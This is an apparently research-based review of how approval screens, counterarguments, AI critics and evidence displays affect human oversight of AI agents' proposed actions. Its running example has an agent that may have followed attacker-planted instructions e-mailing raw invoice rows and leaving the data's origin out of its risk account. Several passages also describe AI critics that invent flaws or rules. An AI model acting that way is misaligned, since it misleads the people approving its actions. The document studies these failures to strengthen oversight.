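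### Which approvals could include a premortem

A full premortem takes far longer than people can spend on an approval prompt. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, says a team can finish one in under 30 minutes, while the Alliance for Decision Education advises setting aside one to two hours. The method is therefore better suited to approving an agent's plan at the start of a job than to approving each command. Product on Purpose also advises against using a premortem for decisions that are trivial or easy to reverse. Some agents, such as Devin, already present a plan before they start work.

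The document's instructions also have the agent help run the premortem, so it takes the approver much less effort. But the document notes that all of the evidence comes from people working without an AI agent. If the agent supplies the reasons for failure, the approver no longer has to search their own memory, and may never recall typing "summary totals only".

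## Counterarguments written by an AI

A language model can write an objection to any proposed action within seconds. People usually have some idea how good their own objections are, but an approver who reads one from a model has to work out whether it is true and whether it matters before deciding.

### Reasons against the advice, shown at high trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested such objections on people with university degrees answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and chose again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version of the science task where it overstated its confidence. Without the AI's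 advice, participants got 67% of the science questions and 74% of the diagnoses right.

When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, doctors with high trust in the AI switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% when trust was higher. These results suggested showing people reasons against the AI's answer only when their trust in the AI was high.

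GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote these counterarguments in advance. Its instructions were to keep endorsing the answer but give one or two reasons it might be wrong. In one case, a seven-year-old had a fever, throat pain and a changed voice. The text supported acute laryngitis but added that pain in the right tonsil and under the jaw might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis. Laryngitis was the right diagnosis, so a doctor who found the objection convincing would have misdiagnosed the child.

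Some participants never saw counterarguments, some always did, and some saw them only after rating their trust above 8. Each condition had 30 people for the science questions and 20 doctors for the diagnoses. When counterarguments appeared only at high trust, over-reliance in those high-trust moments was 10 to 23% lower than among people who never saw them, and accuracy was 8 to 20% higher. Both improvements were significant in all three versions of the experiment. Most results also improved across all disagreements with the AI, but by less.

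People who always saw counterarguments benefited less. When their trust in the overconfident AI was high, they did worse than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read counterarguments less closely when they always appear. Most of the counterarguments were also misleading, because the AI was right on about two-thirds of the problems and they cast doubt on those correct answers too.

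In the high-trust results, people may have been judging better and not just refusing more. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19 to 36%. The drop at the upper end is too large for over-reliance to explain alone, so in at least one version people must also have rejected fewer right answers. If they had only become more cautious, they would have rejected more. Perhaps a weak objection reassures people because they assume it is the strongest anyone could find.

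This is a strong conclusion to draw from small samples, though. The main analysis pooled decisions, so people who often reported high trust counted for more. When the researchers instead averaged by person and required at least three relevant decisions from each, most conditions had fewer than ten people left at high or low trust, and fewer than five for the combined measure. Seeing counterarguments may also have changed people's later trust ratings, so the high-trust moments in different groups may not have been comparable.

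A further experiment replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the science questions. With 30 people in each condition, over-reliance at high trust was 56.4% without any intervention and 42.4% with counterarguments. The model answered each question ten times, and the software showed the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer as the counterargument. If all ten runs agreed, it showed none. A counterargument therefore appeared only when the model's answers had been inconsistent, so its appearance alone was some evidence of error. This was not true of GPT-4o's counterarguments, because every answer had one.

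Using trust in this way on an approval prompt would be hard. Participants found out after every problem whether the AI had been right, while approvers may never learn that a file they sent contained raw rows. Asking for a trust rating at each prompt would also add another question to the screen. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier interactions, and the best had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's own ratings. None was good at picking out moments of high trust. Most also required knowing whether the AI's earlier answers had been right.

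Even a perfect measure of trust might not help much. If 98% of an agent's actions are proper, an approver has good reason to rate their trust at 9 or 10 nearly all the time. Showing objections whenever trust is high would then mean showing them on nearly every prompt, which worked less well in the experiment. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user.

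### Is it the text or the time?

Reading an objection also slows people down, and that alone might improve their decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a pause without any objection, using the science questions and the AI with accurate confidence levels. When trust was above 8, participants saw the AI's answer, were told to consider it carefully, and had to wait 10 seconds before choosing. Over-reliance fell and accuracy rose. Delaying the AI's answer by 10 seconds for people with low trust, with a message that the AI was thinking, did not help.

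Some of the benefit of the counterarguments could have come from the extra time. The researchers made people wait 15 seconds when they showed them explanations supporting the AI's answer, but they do not say whether they did the same with counterarguments. An experiment to separate the two effects would need four groups: one given a counterargument and a wait, one given only a counterargument, one given only a wait, and one given neither.

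An earlier study, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In it, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs: they made their own choice first, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or waited 30 seconds for it. None of the designs showed people a reason against the advice.

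| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| - | - | - | - |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so simply making people wait worked about as well as having them make their own choice first. With all three, people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than they would have with no AI. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

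Overall accuracy barely changed, although people caught many more of the AI's errors. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. That difference matters a great deal when errors are rare. If the AI had been wrong 2% of the time instead of 25%, the same changes would have lowered overall accuracy by four or five percentage points.

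Later results have been mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that showing only part of an explanation reduced over-reliance in experiments with 264 and 210 people. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had also found that people who do enjoy it benefited more from forcing. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) treats this variation between users as an unsolved problem. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made uncritical acceptance worse.

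In the follow-up closest to agent approval, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed, which is a little like a premortem. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

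The assumptions group over-relied least and the what-if group most. The difference between them was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, who clicked "Proceed". The researchers recommend asking about assumptions, but their analyses of feedback accuracy conflict. The assumptions group gave the most accurate feedback in the raw figures, but a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants associated the question with less accurate feedback than in the control group. Participants found the what-if question more helpful. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, too, people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so approvers' preferences are a poor guide to which screen works.

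### Arguing both sides

Instead of attacking the agent's proposal, software could set out the case for and against it and leave the approver to decide. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, compared three such roles for an AI with 140 people, who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People could do this with about 80% accuracy on their own. They first chose a category and then received one of three kinds of help:

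| Role | What the AI showed |
| - | - |
| Recommender | Its preferred category, with words in the text that counted for and against it |
| Analyzer | Words for and against every category, with the two likeliest categories marked but no recommendation |
| Devil's advocate | Words against the person's own choice, and one alternative to consider |

The devil's advocate argued against the person's choice even when the AI's own prediction matched it. An approver about to allow an action would likewise see an objection to allowing it, whether or not allowing it was right.

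The best role for the AI depended on its accuracy. When the AI was 90% accurate, people did best with a plain recommendation, and both other roles led them to reject more of its correct judgments. When it was 65% accurate, the analyzer and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance compared with a recommendation. People were also most accurate with the analyzer, though its advantage was significant only over the devil's advocate, which caused more under-reliance. Most agents are more like the 90% AI, since their proposals are usually proper. That counts against arguing both sides of every action, although highlighted words are a crude form of argument and a well-written case might do better.

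A second opinion has a similar effect even without an argument. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Participants saw an AI's answer, which was right for 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw another person's answer. In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion made participants less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers (over-reliance) and more likely to reject its right ones (under-reliance). Accuracy did not change significantly. The drop in over-reliance was larger, but there were three times as many chances to reject a right answer as to accept a wrong one. If the effects were the same size with an agent that is right 49 times as often as it is wrong, people would reject many more right answers for each wrong one they caught.

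In their third experiment, 336 people judged reviews, and some of them could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once over-relied on the AI less without under-relying on it more, but only when the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI. People who ask for help may differ from those who don't, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of whole groups. It still suggests trying a "Show objections" button, which would keep routine prompts short, although an approver who suspects nothing is unlikely to press it.

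Presenting an alternative can also fail to reduce over-reliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with another option. People followed wrong advice about as often as they did with a one-sided explanation. The researchers point out that whenever the AI's choice was poor, the other option was even worse, so the comparison made the poor choice look good. If a user asked for a file of totals, an agent could similarly compare "e-mail report.csv to the auditor" with "post report.csv on the company website", and neither option would be the file the user asked for.

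The explanations were no better when people had already made their own choice, though other studies had found that deciding first made people less likely to follow wrong advice. Here the text argued specifically against the person's answer, which the researchers think made it more persuasive. An AI that can write a good objection to a bad action can also write one to a sound human judgment.

People have long assigned a devil's advocate in meetings, with uneven results. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people who had to argue a position they did not hold raised superficial or unpersuasive objections. The role can also strain relations with colleagues. Giving the role to an AI avoids that strain, and the same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a devil's advocate built on a language model improved groups' risk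 predictions under some conditions. But the AI's objections may still be weak, because it can be given much the same task as those people. In the diagnosis experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to object even to answers it had judged correct.

### Objections from the agent or from a second model

The agent that proposes an action can draw on the history of the job. For example, it can state that report.csv came from raw invoice rows, which a second model could not discover from the e-mail request alone. However, if the agent has followed instructions planted by an attacker, those instructions may also shape its account of what could go wrong. It might warn that the attachment is large but leave out where the data came from.

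An agent may also repeat its own mistake when someone asks it to criticise the result. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) provides indirect evidence for this. It tested AI reviewers on 114 pairs of hardware designs written as code. Each pair contained a correct version and a faulty one, and the reviewer saw one version at a time with the specification. Three models each reviewed the designs five times, and each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94% of them. Taking a majority vote did not improve accuracy, because the errors were mostly systematic and recurred across reviews.

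Three of the weaker reviewers also improved by 8 percentage points on average when they had to write their reasons before the verdict instead of after it. Telling reviewers to trace the logic step by step did not help if the verdict still came first. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the design and reached the opposite conclusion. If agents behave similarly, asking for objections will work better before the agent settles on an action than at the approval prompt, when the proposal is already written.

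A second model can make different errors from the first, but how much it helps depends on how good it is. In Mahmud's test, a vote among three models from different companies reached 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model. Replacing a weak critic with a strong one would therefore help about as much as adding two more critics. A second model also needs the job's history to make a specific objection, but the more of that history it reads, the more of an attacker's text it may read too. Anthropic keeps tool results from its classifier for this reason.

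Little is known about whether approvers would respond differently to an AI's criticism of itself than to criticism from elsewhere. Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a person and others that it came from another AI, and the effects were similar. That suggests that the content matters more than the label, but the study did not compare self-criticism with outside criticism. *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes an experiment that comes closer. Medical students and clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive case, either from one system or from two rival systems. The researchers were still collecting data when they described the design.

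### Critics that find more flaws and invent more

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) studied CriticGPT, OpenAI's code-reviewing model, and found that AI critics that invented bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive reviews than people working alone, but the AI critics invented problems and raised trivial ones far more often than humans did.

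An AI critic has a threshold for objecting, just as an approver has one for refusing. With a lower threshold, the critic catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Designers can adjust the threshold through the critic's instructions or training, but the OpenAI researchers did not know where to set it.

Different critics, however, are not all on the same scale. These are five of the 12 reviewers in Mahmud's test. The last column applies their error rates to a stream of work in which 2% of items are faulty:

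| Reviewer | Faulty designs missed | Correct designs rejected | Objections that would be right at a 2% fault rate |
| - | - | - | - |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 3% |

The first three reviewers show the trade-off, since each misses fewer faults than the one above it but rejects more correct designs. GPT-5.4 misses as many faults as Claude Haiku 5.5 and rejects 16 times as many correct designs, so it is a worse critic. All five would look excellent if they were judged only by the faults they caught, but an approver who saw GPT-4.1's objections would soon learn to ignore them.

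*PRISM* (2026), which tested AI systems that review scientific papers, also found that a critic can be thorough without inventing many flaws. Reviewer2, one of the systems, found 64% of the critical flaws, while human reviewers found 31%. Only about 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 listed were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. All the invented flaws were minor. If that held for agent actions, a prompt could show only the critic's most serious objections and avoid most of the false ones. Mahmud's results are less reassuring because a false objection was often enough to get the whole design rejected.

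Mahmud found that some of the wrongful rejections misapplied a rule of the programming language, and others relied on requirements that were not in the specification. For the auditor e-mail, an invented requirement would be "company policy forbids sending CSV files" when there is no such policy. An approver can't easily tell an invented rule from a real one they have forgotten, and looking for a policy that does not exist could take much longer than 30 seconds.

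Critics can also be right to reject an item but give a false reason. Across all 12 reviewers, 94% of the objections to faulty designs identified the real fault. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs and correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A false reason can do harm even when the action is bad, because an approver who checks the reason and finds it false may conclude that the action is fine and allow it.

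Tests of critics should use real mistakes made by AI systems. Mahmud had both real and artificial errors for 42 designs, where each artificial error was a single small change to correct code. On these designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real errors but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that real errors are harder to spot because they sit in code that a model generated to look right. An agent's overreach is probably harder to spot for the same reason, since it usually looks like a plausible step in the job.

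An invented objection does less damage if the approver can dismiss it quickly. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI that proposed an exit and sometimes explained its route. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports that written turn-by-turn directions did not reduce over-reliance, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. Drawing the route on the maze did reduce over-reliance on hard mazes, because people could see where the line ran through a wall, and the effect was strongest when the line changed colour there.

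If an AI critic objects that "This file may contain more detail than the auditor should receive", the approver has to open the file and read it to find out whether the objection is right. The approver could confirm or dismiss "Column C of report.csv lists individual invoices" at a glance. Designers could require the critic to point to something the approver can check this quickly, and have the software withhold any objection that doesn't.

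## Evidence and uncertainty shown without a verdict

If a useful objection has to point to something the approver can check, a designer could show that evidence and leave out the objection. For the auditor e-mail, the screen would show only that the agent built report.csv from raw invoice rows. The approver would have to work out what this implies, which takes effort, but the software could not mislead them with a wrong conclusion.

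### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

Jain and colleagues compared these choices in the most detail. They asked people recruited online, without fact-checking training, to judge whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Trained raters had already determined the right answer for all 1,918 sentences.

An AI fact-checker worked on the same sentences. It split each one into claims, searched the web, picked out exact quotations, explained what they implied, and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual participants working alone, so on most sentences people would have done best to copy the AI. The exception was 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, while a majority vote of unaided participants was right on 71.3%.

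The researchers tested ten screens on these harder sentences, with a separate group of about 72 people for each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are five of the ten:

| What people saw | Right overall | Right when the AI's verdict was right | Right when the AI's verdict was wrong |
| - | - | - | - |
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
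| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for people without help, but the appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the breakdown.

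Quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but they also led people to accept its mistakes, and the effects nearly cancelled out. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong, though not significantly.

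The experiment only weakly supports the conclusion that people judge better from facts than from arguments. The gain from quotations over no help had a p-value of 0.023, and with nine kinds of help to compare, one result like that could easily be luck. Quotations did significantly better than the opposed arguments and than a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the full output.

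"Wrong" also refers to the AI's verdict, which people in the quotations group never saw. The researchers point out that the quotations behind a wrong verdict may have been sound. The experiment therefore can't show how people would cope with misleading evidence. On an approval prompt, misleading evidence might be a true statement that the auditor is on the approved list, which the agent selected because it supports sending the e-mail.

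The opposed arguments were a simple form of debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was inaccurate. People did about as well as without help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong, so they may have ignored the arguments. The text was twice as long as on the next-longest screen, and nobody had trained the model to argue an assigned side. A better debate might help, but an approver with a few seconds is even less likely to read both arguments.

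Participants in these experiments spent about four minutes on each sentence, and every kind of help slowed them down. People who saw only search results took the longest, presumably because they had to find the relevant parts themselves. Even when the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for high accuracy, people who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong.

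### Sending only the doubtful cases to people

Since people were better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low, Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict only when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority vote on the other 280 sentences. Accuracy on the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3% with unaided people, and to 91.3% with people who saw search results and quotations.

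Some of that last step probably came from practice. The researchers opened the final run to people who had taken part before, and in a later wave, routing to practised people reached 90.3% without any help and 90.5% with quotations. The votes also combined several people's answers, whereas an approval prompt usually has one approver. If a single person with quotations, at average accuracy (75.1% on the 280 sentences), had replaced the vote, the whole system would have been right about 89.8% of the time. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which tends to inflate the result.

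Routing can't catch mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The figures imply that about 125 of the AI's wrong verdicts were above the cut-off, so no person reviewed them, and these made up three-quarters of the errors left in the 91.3% system. A similar scheme for agents would run the actions that a checking model rated harmless with high confidence and send the rest to a person. But if that model had no record of how the agent made report.csv, it could rate the e-mail harmless 50 times out of 50.

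The later wave also shows that assistance can stop helping over time. Unaided people were right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it significantly, to 70.0%. People who can already do the job have less to gain from an assistant and more to lose by deferring to it. Approvers who answer dozens of prompts a day are practised at answering them, but perhaps not at spotting bad actions.

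### Miller's case against recommendations

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues for withholding verdicts on more general grounds. Miller describes two friends who give advice: Bluster, who tells you what to do and defends the answer, and Prudence, who asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which they preferred, only three chose Bluster, yet most AI advice works like Bluster's. People tend to ignore such advice or fixate on it, and explanations that defend it do little to help them notice its mistakes.

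Miller's alternative, called evaluative AI, narrows the options and lets the person choose which to examine. In one example, a doctor is identifying a skin lesion, and the software highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the features that favour it, such as scarring and occasional bleeding, and those that count against it, such as itching and an asymmetric shape. The doctor can do the same for the other two. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, a 2026 paper, develops the idea into a network in which symptoms support or attack diagnoses, and diagnoses support or attack treatments.

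In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is encouraging for anyone designing approval prompts, because an approver who leans towards "yes" and checks for one contrary fact is doing something similar.

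However, an agent's request is already a recommendation. A designer can remove the agent's argument for sending the file but can't hide that the agent has asked to send it. Miller also intends the method for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, when people have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale. The method could suit approving a plan or a large payment, but not approving dozens of shell commands in a morning.

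### Four tests with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal on 302 people who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. The software expressed each piece of evidence as a weight:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price band) / P(feature | other price bands)]

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. It is positive when the evidence favours a price band and negative when the evidence counts against it. One group saw the AI's recommended price band and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price band it concerned, and a third saw the evidence about all three price bands.

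| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence with the price hidden | Evidence about all three prices |
| - | - | - | - |
| Over-reliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

People who saw the evidence about all three prices had the best error score, which also reflects how sure they were, and they took no longer than the others. But the AI was wrong about half of the houses. If it had been right 98% of the time, the same changes in people's decisions would have led them to accept about four fewer wrong answers and reject about 65 more right ones per 1,000. That would be barely worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

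The researchers also describe a problem they call deceptive evidence. For one expensive house, every piece of evidence favoured a medium price, and all the participants who explained their choices picked medium. Leaving out the verdict did not protect them, because the evidence alone led them to the same wrong answer.

A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Some could click to see evidence on either side, some saw it immediately, and others had a recommendation, a recommendation with evidence, or no help. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, and the group that most closely followed Miller's design had the worst average score. The groups with evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per decision, compared with 41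 for people without it. People with any help from the AI also mentioned fewer of the strangers' characteristics when they described how they had decided, which suggests that they relied on the AI for some of their reasoning.

Exploring evidence without a recommendation did not improve accuracy in Benk and Miller's experiment either. But people who did so needed the same amount of evidence to report a theme throughout the session, while those who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, needed less and less. For someone approving actions all day, that stability could matter more than a small gain in accuracy, although 20 decisions are too few to show how long it would last.

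The strongest evidence in favour of recommendations comes from a study of doctors. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for each patient. A panel of experts had already rated every combination.

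| Advice shown | Best treatments chosen | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
| - | - | - |
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw recommendations did best, although most of the recommendations were poor. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid, but not significantly better than those who got no advice. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these choices were usually much better than choices further away. Several wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

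A warning about what to avoid resembles disconfirming evidence, so its poor result is worrying. When the warnings were wrong, physicians chose the treatments named in the warnings only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice. But these warnings gave verdicts, such as "avoid this treatment", rather than evidence, such as "this patient's lungs are filling with fluid". The physicians could also improve a bad recommendation by changing the dose. An approver who can only say yes or no can't do that, which is a good reason to let approvers edit an action as well as refuse it.

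### Whether people open the evidence

Evidence can only help people who look at it, and in Kornowicz's experiment, 63% of those who had to click for the evidence did so in every round. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found similar interest among 208 people checking claims from fact-checking websites. Participants saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. They then chose between using the AI's answer and doing more research, which is closer to an approver's choice than the choices in most experiments.

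Participants opened both documents for every claim in 64% of cases, and only three people never opened any. They reported using the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In earlier studies that linked to evidence on outside websites, only 10 to 28% of people followed the links. Putting the evidence on the same screen probably explains part of the difference, but participants also had up to five minutes per claim and little else to do.

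The researchers also varied the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a percentage. This made no significant difference to how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. However, people without a written explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 55 to 57% for the other groups. The explanations apparently replaced some of the checking. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident but left their accuracy at about 49%, the same as when they saw only the AI's answer.

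Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people assess the AI. That is plausible, since participants followed 73% of its correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones. But every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them. The documents also didn't name their sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of reliability. An approver might similarly trust "4,212 rows processed" too much because it looks precise.

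### Numbers, hedges and highlights

When the software doesn't have a decisive fact, it can show how unsure it is, most simply as a percentage. A percentage can change people's decisions even when it doesn't indicate whether the AI is right. In the fact-checking study, people followed the AI 63% of the time when its certainty was high and 47% when it was low, although the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often in both cases.

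The confidence percentage in Jain and colleagues' study was much better, since their AI was right more often when its confidence was higher. People who saw it alongside a verdict still over-relied on the AI, even though its confidence was 62% or lower for all 280 of those sentences. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly found that an AI teammate's stated confidence did little to predict whether people switched to its answer.

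There are two other reasons why a good percentage may not lead to good decisions. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people sensibly accepted more of an AI's high-confidence answers but did no better overall, because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them. In another study it reviews, by Rechkemmer and Yin, the accuracy people had seen affected their decisions more than the AI's stated confidence. An approver who has watched an agent succeed 200 times will probably not worry much about a confidence of 71% on the next action.

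A confidence percentage that a language model reports about itself is even less trustworthy. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the confidence a model reports reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. A model may therefore report high confidence in sending the e-mail because it has already settled on sending it, which doesn't help the approver.

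Verbal hedges mostly seem to make people more cautious in general. In one experiment reviewed in the paper on referential uncertainty, hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy. The wording may matter, since other research found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal version. General warnings have the same weakness. In a preregistered experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of asking AI about health lowered trust but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on the AI.

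Highlighting the doubtful parts of a text should be more useful, because it tells people where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this with 192 people answering eight hard medical questions. An AI answered each question, and half its answers were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words, darker for less certain ones.

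None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, and more detail did not make people more careful. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as if the scores were a substitute for checking. The three displays used different methods to measure uncertainty, so layout alone may not explain the differences between them.

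One possible reason is that marking some words as doubtful makes the others look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring parts of a text, warns of this. Methods that compare repeated answers give their lowest uncertainty to mistakes that the model repeats every time, so the worst errors can be left unhighlighted. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that people who see highlights must still work out, in limited time, how each uncertain part affects their task and what to do about it.

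### Doubts about facts, intent and effects

Nearly all of these experiments concern uncertainty about facts, such as whether a claim is true or a diagnosis is right. An approver may also face two other kinds of uncertainty. The user's request may be ambiguous to the agent, and the effects of an action may be unknown. A single score such as "70% confident" combines all three, although each calls for a different response.

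| Source of doubt | Example | What could resolve it |
| - | - | - |
| Facts | There is no record of which data went into report.csv. | Opening the file or finding the missing record |
| The user's intent | "Summary totals only" could mean one total per supplier or one for the whole year. | Asking the user |
| The action's effect | This script may delete files outside the project folder. | Running it on a copy first, or making sure the user can undo it |

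When the doubt is about a fact, the experiments support showing the approver a specific item they can check rather than a score. A notice that the item is missing, such as Hossain and colleagues' "unknown", helps only if the approver can do something about the gap. If they can't open the relevant file or ask anyone about it, the notice just gives them a general reason to be nervous.

Doubts about intent are different because the approver is often the user and already knows the answer. Instead of giving a percentage, the agent could ask "Do you want one total per supplier, or one for the whole year?", which the user could answer in a few seconds. It should ask before it builds the file, since by the time the approval prompt appears it has already guessed. The question also has to come from a real ambiguity. An agent that has followed an attacker's instructions may find nothing ambiguous about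 sending the raw rows, so it won't ask.

An approver who isn't the user, such as a manager approving a colleague's payment, may have no more information than the agent about what the user intended. In that case, the prompt should go to the user first. None of the experiments on uncertainty displays tested this or compared a clarifying question with a confidence score.

Doubts about an action's effects are the hardest for an approver to resolve by thinking. Someone who reads "this script may delete other files" can't find out whether it will by rereading the warning. With the provisional copies that Zhong and colleagues built, the approver could check what the script did to a copy of the files, though this approach doesn't work for e-mails.

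## Approval screens tested on agent actions

Few experiments have asked people to judge an agent's proposed actions while varying what the screen showed. The closest is by Hossain and colleagues, whose invoice example is used throughout the earlier sections.

### Four screens for the same requests

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers who responded through social media. Each used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests involving e-mail and calendars, cloud documents, or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

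| Screen | What it showed for the auditor request |
| - | - |
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action |
| Exact arguments | The description, plus the tool, recipient and attachment |
| Event log | All of that, plus the user's restriction and every recorded step in time order |
| Linked consequences | The same facts as the log, with the restriction at the top, the relevant steps highlighted, and a statement connecting the raw rows, the attachment and the auditor |

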